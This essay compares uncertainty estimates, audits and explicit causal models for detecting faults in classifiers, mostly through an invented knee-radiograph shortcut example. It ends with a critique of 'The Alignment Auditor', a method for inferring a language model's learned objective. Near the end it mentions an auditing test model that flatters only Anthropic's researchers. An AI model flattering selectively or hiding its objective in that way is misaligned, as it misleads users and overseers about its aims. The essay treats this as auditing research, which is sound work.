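Neither text discusses guaranteed safe AI by name, but Dalrymple and colleagues had already answered related objections. They want the world model to represent its own uncertainty, and they want people to be able to monitor it during operation. Their design for a self-driving car includes monitors that check whether the assumed conditions still hold and, if they don't, hand control to a backup system that makes weaker assumptions.

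Dalrymple and colleagues also reply to the claim that the world is too complex to model accurately. They argue that an AI system could endanger humanity only if it could plan reliably, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument supports the possibility of accurate models more than that of readable ones, because a dangerous system might plan with a latent simulator that no person could audit. They also accept that readability and accuracy may conflict.

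Their most general reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model "simply makes these assumptions explicit". This is true of the assumptions that somebody writes down. The braking program doesn't specify whether the camera can distinguish ice from water. An engineer could add the camera's error rate to the model, where a reader could question it. But that rate would come from testing the camera's neural network on a sample of roads, so the guarantee would also depend on new roads resembling the sample.

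## One faulty classifier examined by all three methods

This section uses an invented example, so we know the fault in advance and can see which method exposes it. An engineer has 1,000 training radiographs of knees, and a hospital tag appears on all 500 of the arthritic knees but on none of the 500 healthy ones. She trains five networks that differ only in their random seeds, and all five classify every held-out image correctly. A network could do this using either the tag or the bone, because the two always go together in her data. She then tests the networks on images of healthy knees with a tag.

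She also draws a causal graph in which arthritis changes the joint and makes a patient more likely to attend the specialist hospital, which prints the tag. No arrow runs from the tag to arthritis, so adding a tag to an image cannot change the correct diagnosis.

### Case 1: three networks use the tag and two use the bone

For a tagged healthy knee, three networks give arthritis a probability of 0.99 and two give it 0.01. The average is about 0.60 and the total uncertainty is 0.97 bits. Each network's own entropy is 0.08 bits, so the epistemic part is about 0.89 bits.

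This is a strong warning, but it doesn't show that the tag is the cause. The figure would be the same if the networks disagreed about a metal screw. The warning also appears only on images that have just one of the tag and the disease, and all five networks agree on the held-out images.

The warning can be useful even if nobody finds its cause. At a clinic that prints no tags, the networks would agree about healthy knees and disagree about every arthritic one. Their average output for an arthritic knee would be about 0.40, so the ensemble would classify it as healthy. But if the engineer sent every image with high disagreement to a radiologist, the radiologist would see all the missed cases.

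An audit can identify the cause. When the engineer pastes a tag onto a healthy knee, three networks change their answers and two do not. If she tests only the ensemble, she should record its probabilities as well as its answers. If only two networks relied on the tag, it would raise the average probability from 0.01 to 0.40 without changing the ensemble's answer, and the spurious score would be zero because it counts only changed answers.

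Here the majority is wrong. The causal graph shows which networks to trust, because it gives the tag no effect on the disease.

Whether she gets any warning depends partly on luck. If each training run has a 60% chance of settling on the tag, there is a 91% chance that five runs will produce some networks that use the tag and some that use the bone. If each run has a 95% chance, there is a 77% chance that all five networks will use the tag, and she would need to train 14 for a better than even chance that at least one used the bone.

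### Case 2: all five networks use the tag

Now every network gives the tagged healthy knee a 0.99 probability of arthritis, so their agreement doesn't reveal the fault. To expose it, the engineer has to add or remove the tag. The networks label every healthy knee "arthritis" when she adds a tag and every arthritic knee "healthy" when she erases it.

She also needs a control, because pasting anything onto a radiograph might change a network's prediction. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* describes a controlled test in which researchers swapped the markers labeling the patient's left or right side between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative radiograph. A marker more common in positive images raised the predicted odds of disease, and the opposite swap lowered them. These changes were significantly larger than those from swapping random patches of the same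 size.

The causal graph shows the tag affecting the image but not the disease, which gives the engineer a reason to test the tag. She has to know that the images carry tags and that a tag is not a sign of arthritis. The graph doesn't reveal the fault by itself, because the networks don't use it.

The same kind of test can also show that a suspected shortcut doesn't explain a model's performance. Salman, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Analysis of Routine Preoperative Knee Radiographs*, studied patients about to have one knee replaced. Their network used a radiograph of the other knee to predict whether surgeons would replace that one too within five years. With a single frontal image, it reached an AUC of 0.837 on test patients. Blanking everything that resembled a printed marker lowered the AUC by only 0.001, so markers can't explain the network's overall performance. The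 small change doesn't rule out an effect on individual patients, because at most 18.5% of the images contained such a marker.

Salman and colleagues also covered the joint, and the AUC fell only to 0.800. When they showed the network only the joint, the AUC was 0.802. Neither change was clearly different from zero. The rest of the image therefore contains much of the information the network can use. Some of that information may be medical, such as the shape of the bones, and some may come from the equipment. The researchers could not check the equipment's influence because the dataset did not identify the scanner, its manufacturer or the site.

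### The same fault with an invisible cue

Suppose the hospital prints no tags but images its arthritis patients on a newer X-ray machine, which leaves a faint pattern of noise that people can't see. All five networks use the pattern. Their disagreement is again zero, but now the engineer can't spot the cause in a heatmap or erase it from the images.

Knee radiographs contain information that readers would not expect. Researchers led by Dartmouth Health trained networks on images from the Osteoarthritis Initiative to predict which patients avoided beer or refried beans. The Medical Independent (2025) reports AUCs of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. A knee is unlikely to show what a person eats, and the article attributes such results to confounding variables, including differences in X-ray equipment.

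The causal graph is more useful here than in the case of the visible tag, because the engineer can include the machine without seeing its effect or knowing which pixels are responsible. She only needs hospital records showing that the two groups of patients went to different machines. She can then ask for radiographs of a few healthy volunteers on the newer machine, and the networks will classify them all as arthritic.

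She can't run this test on her existing images, because they include no image of a healthy knee taken on the newer machine. All three methods leave the fault hidden if nobody recorded which machine took each image, or if she doesn't think of the machine.

### Case 3: the label records referral for surgery

In the last case, all five networks base their predictions on the bone, because the images contain no tag or other shortcut. But the label "arthritis" records whether a doctor referred the patient for surgery. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 patients have arthritis and doctors referred only the 500 with the most advanced disease. The networks learn to recognise those 500 and classify the other 200 arthritis patients as healthy with 99% confidence.

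The networks match the true diagnosis for only 80% of the patients and miss 200 of the 700 with arthritis. Yet they pass every test scored against the label. Their accuracy is perfect, they agree with one another, their confidence matches their success rate, and subgroup tests find no errors. Pasting a tag onto an image does not change their predictions, and heatmaps highlight the joint.

Testing a model at another hospital won't reveal a problem with its label if the new data use the same kind of label. *Forecasting knee arthroplasty surgery with deep learning* (Musbahi, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts the "need" for a knee replacement but was trained on whether patients received one. Its AUC was 0.85 on held-out patients and 0.79 on a separate American cohort, where the label was again surgery. The 0.79 is evidence that the model can predict surgery elsewhere,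 but not that the patients who had surgery were the ones who needed it. The model's heatmaps focused on the joint, though the researchers caution that this does not validate its clinical reasoning.

Salman and colleagues are explicit about the difference, and call their own outcome "a healthcare-utilization event, not a biological one".

The best-known fault of this kind was in a commercial algorithm that helped American health systems choose patients for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) reports that the algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care instead of illness. Because Black patients had less access to care, less money was spent on them than on equally sick white patients, so they were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to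 46.5%. The researchers found the fault by comparing the scores with signs of uncontrolled illness, which were not part of the label the algorithm was trained to predict.

Comparing accuracy between the groups would not have revealed the fault, because models predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients, according to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*. That study proposes a measure for comparing possible labels on a small sample, though someone still has to think of the better label and collect it. The researchers tried the measure on 1,024 patients, 3% of their data, with total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions as the candidate labels.

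Building an explicit model helps the engineer because she has to specify what the label means. Once she draws arthritis and referral as separate variables, a doctor can point out that severity, insurance and personal choice also affect referral. To measure the resulting error, she needs correct diagnoses for some of the patients. Since one patient in five has the wrong label, a radiologist who rereads 20 randomly chosen images has a 99% chance of seeing at least one that is mislabeled.

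The table sets out the results.

| Fault | Uncertainty estimate | Audit | Explicit model | What the investigator must have or know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five networks use the tag | 0.89 bits epistemic, with no cause named | Adding the tag changes three networks' answers | Gives the tag no effect on disease, so the other two networks are right | For the warning, only images that separate tag and disease; for the cause, the tag |
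| All five use the tag | No warning | Adding or removing the tag changes every answer | Lists the tag as something to test | That images carry tags, and that tags are not signs of disease |
| All five use an invisible trace of the machine | No warning | Healthy knees imaged on the newer machine expose the fault | Lists the machine, if its author thought of it | Which machine took which images |
| The label records referral | No warning | Tests against the label pass, but a second diagnosis exposes the fault | Separates referral from arthritis | How staff assigned the label, and correct diagnoses for a sample |

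### Using one method to guide another

The engineer can use high disagreement to choose images for an audit. In Case 1, she could compare the clinic's most disputed radiographs with the undisputed ones. Low disagreement is no reason to skip the audit, because three of the four faults in the table produce no disagreement.

She can also use the causal graph as a list of tests. She changes each variable that affects the image but not the disease, and checks whether the networks' predictions change. If they do, she collects images that break the link between that variable and the disease, such as tagged healthy knees, and retrains the networks. If an unexpected feature changes the predictions, she adds it to the graph. The COVID-19 researchers similarly altered images to test features that their heatmaps had highlighted.

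An engineer who has never noticed the tag will leave it out of both the graph and the audit, so the two methods can fail together. They would be more independent if someone else drew the graph, perhaps a radiographer who works at both sites.

### Inferring a language model's objective

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) combine an audit of a language model with a Bayesian uncertainty estimate. They use the text the model writes to try to infer the objective it learned in training. Several objectives can explain the same text, just as the tag and the bone explain the same labels, so they infer a probability distribution over objectives instead of choosing one.

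The method needs two versions of the model, from before and after the training under investigation. For each prompt, it takes a completion o⁺ from the trained version and a completion o⁻ from the earlier one. It represents the objective as a reward R(o) = Σ θᵢφᵢ(o), where the features φᵢ(o) are numbers computed from the model's hidden states and the weights θᵢ are unknown. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choices between two options, the probability that the objective favours o⁺ is

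P = 1 / (1 + exp(−α[R(o⁺) − R(o⁻)]))

where α is a fixed constant. The researchers start with a prior centred on zero for every weight and approximate the posterior by variational inference, treating the weights as independent. They divide the pairs into five rounds and use the posterior from each round as the prior for the next.

To test this, they needed models whose objective they already knew. They trained models of 70 million to 8 billion parameters to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, and then tried to recover that reward from completions of about 20 tokens. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the inferred reward ranked the trained model's completion higher in 75% of pairs and separated toxic from harmless text with an AUC of 0.83. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the figures were 77% and 0.92. When the hidden objective was helpfulness, both models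 reached about 73% and an AUC of about 0.70.

The researchers then retrained the original 1-billion-parameter model with the inferred reward. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". With rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluently, and toxicity fell about as much as it had with the real classifier. This is good practical evidence that the later rewards captured much of the objective.

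### Flagging text the inference cannot handle

Bou and colleagues also tested whether the posterior could show where the inferred reward was unreliable. They inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tried to pick out the affected outputs. The toxicity classifier's score did little better than chance, with an AUC of 0.55 to 0.58. The average inferred reward had an AUC of 0.63 to 0.70, and the variance of the reward across the posterior had an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88. This variance had a correlation of 0.989 with the distance between a text's features and the training data.

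That correlation follows largely from the method's design. With independent weights, the variance is Σ σᵢ²φᵢ(o)², where σᵢ is the uncertainty about weight i. The researchers scaled the features so that typical text lies near zero, so the variance grows as text becomes less typical. This makes the signal useful for detecting unusual text, but a keyword that accompanied the rewarded completions throughout the data would not be unusual, so it could mislead the inference without raising the variance, like the tag in Case 2.

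### Whether a narrower posterior means less ambiguity

Bou and colleagues measure ambiguity by the log-determinant of the posterior covariance, which here is the sum of the weights' log variances. This measure fell in every round. They treat such a fall as evidence that the data are ruling out rival objectives, and say that a rise would suggest conflicting data or a misspecified reward.

The model's mathematics doesn't support either reading. When the approximation fits as well as it can, each pair raises the precision 1/σᵢ² of a weight by the average of α²P(1 − P)(φᵢ(o⁺) − φᵢ(o⁻))². This increase is never negative, so the posterior narrows even if the pairs conflict or the reward is misspecified.

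Treating the weights as independent can also hide the ambiguity that the audit is meant to measure. Suppose the trained model's completions are always one unit politer and one unit shorter than the earlier model's. The data then constrain only the sum of the weights on politeness and brevity, not their difference. If each weight starts with a variance of 1, the variance of the difference should stay at 2 however many pairs are added. But once the data have added 99 to each weight's precision, the independence approximation gives a variance of 0.02, which is a hundred times too small.

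A comparison on the smaller Llama model raises a related doubt. A single round of inference gave a log-determinant of −196, and five successive rounds gave −897, with nearly the same accuracy (76% and 75%). With one weight for each of the 2,048 numbers in the model's hidden states, a typical weight's standard deviation was only about 16% smaller after five rounds, though the researchers call the improvement dramatic. If both runs used the same pairs, exact Bayesian updating would have given the same posterior each time, so the difference would have to come from the approximation. If the single round used fewer pairs, some of the difference comes from the extra data.

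### Assumptions the Alignment Auditor adds

Bou and colleagues acknowledge that a linear reward may be too simple for complex behaviour and that poor features can hide the structure of a task. They also acknowledge that they tested only small and medium-sized models, using a classifier in place of human judgement. They call the linear reward interpretable, but its weights apply to unnamed hidden-state features, so a reader can't search it for a false assumption as she could the engineer's causal graph.

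The reward also depends only on the completion, not the prompt. It can represent a preference for flattering text, but not for flattering only one company's staff. For a model like the AuditBench model that praised only Anthropic's researchers, the posterior would therefore be misspecified, like the posterior over straight lines fitted to a sine curve.
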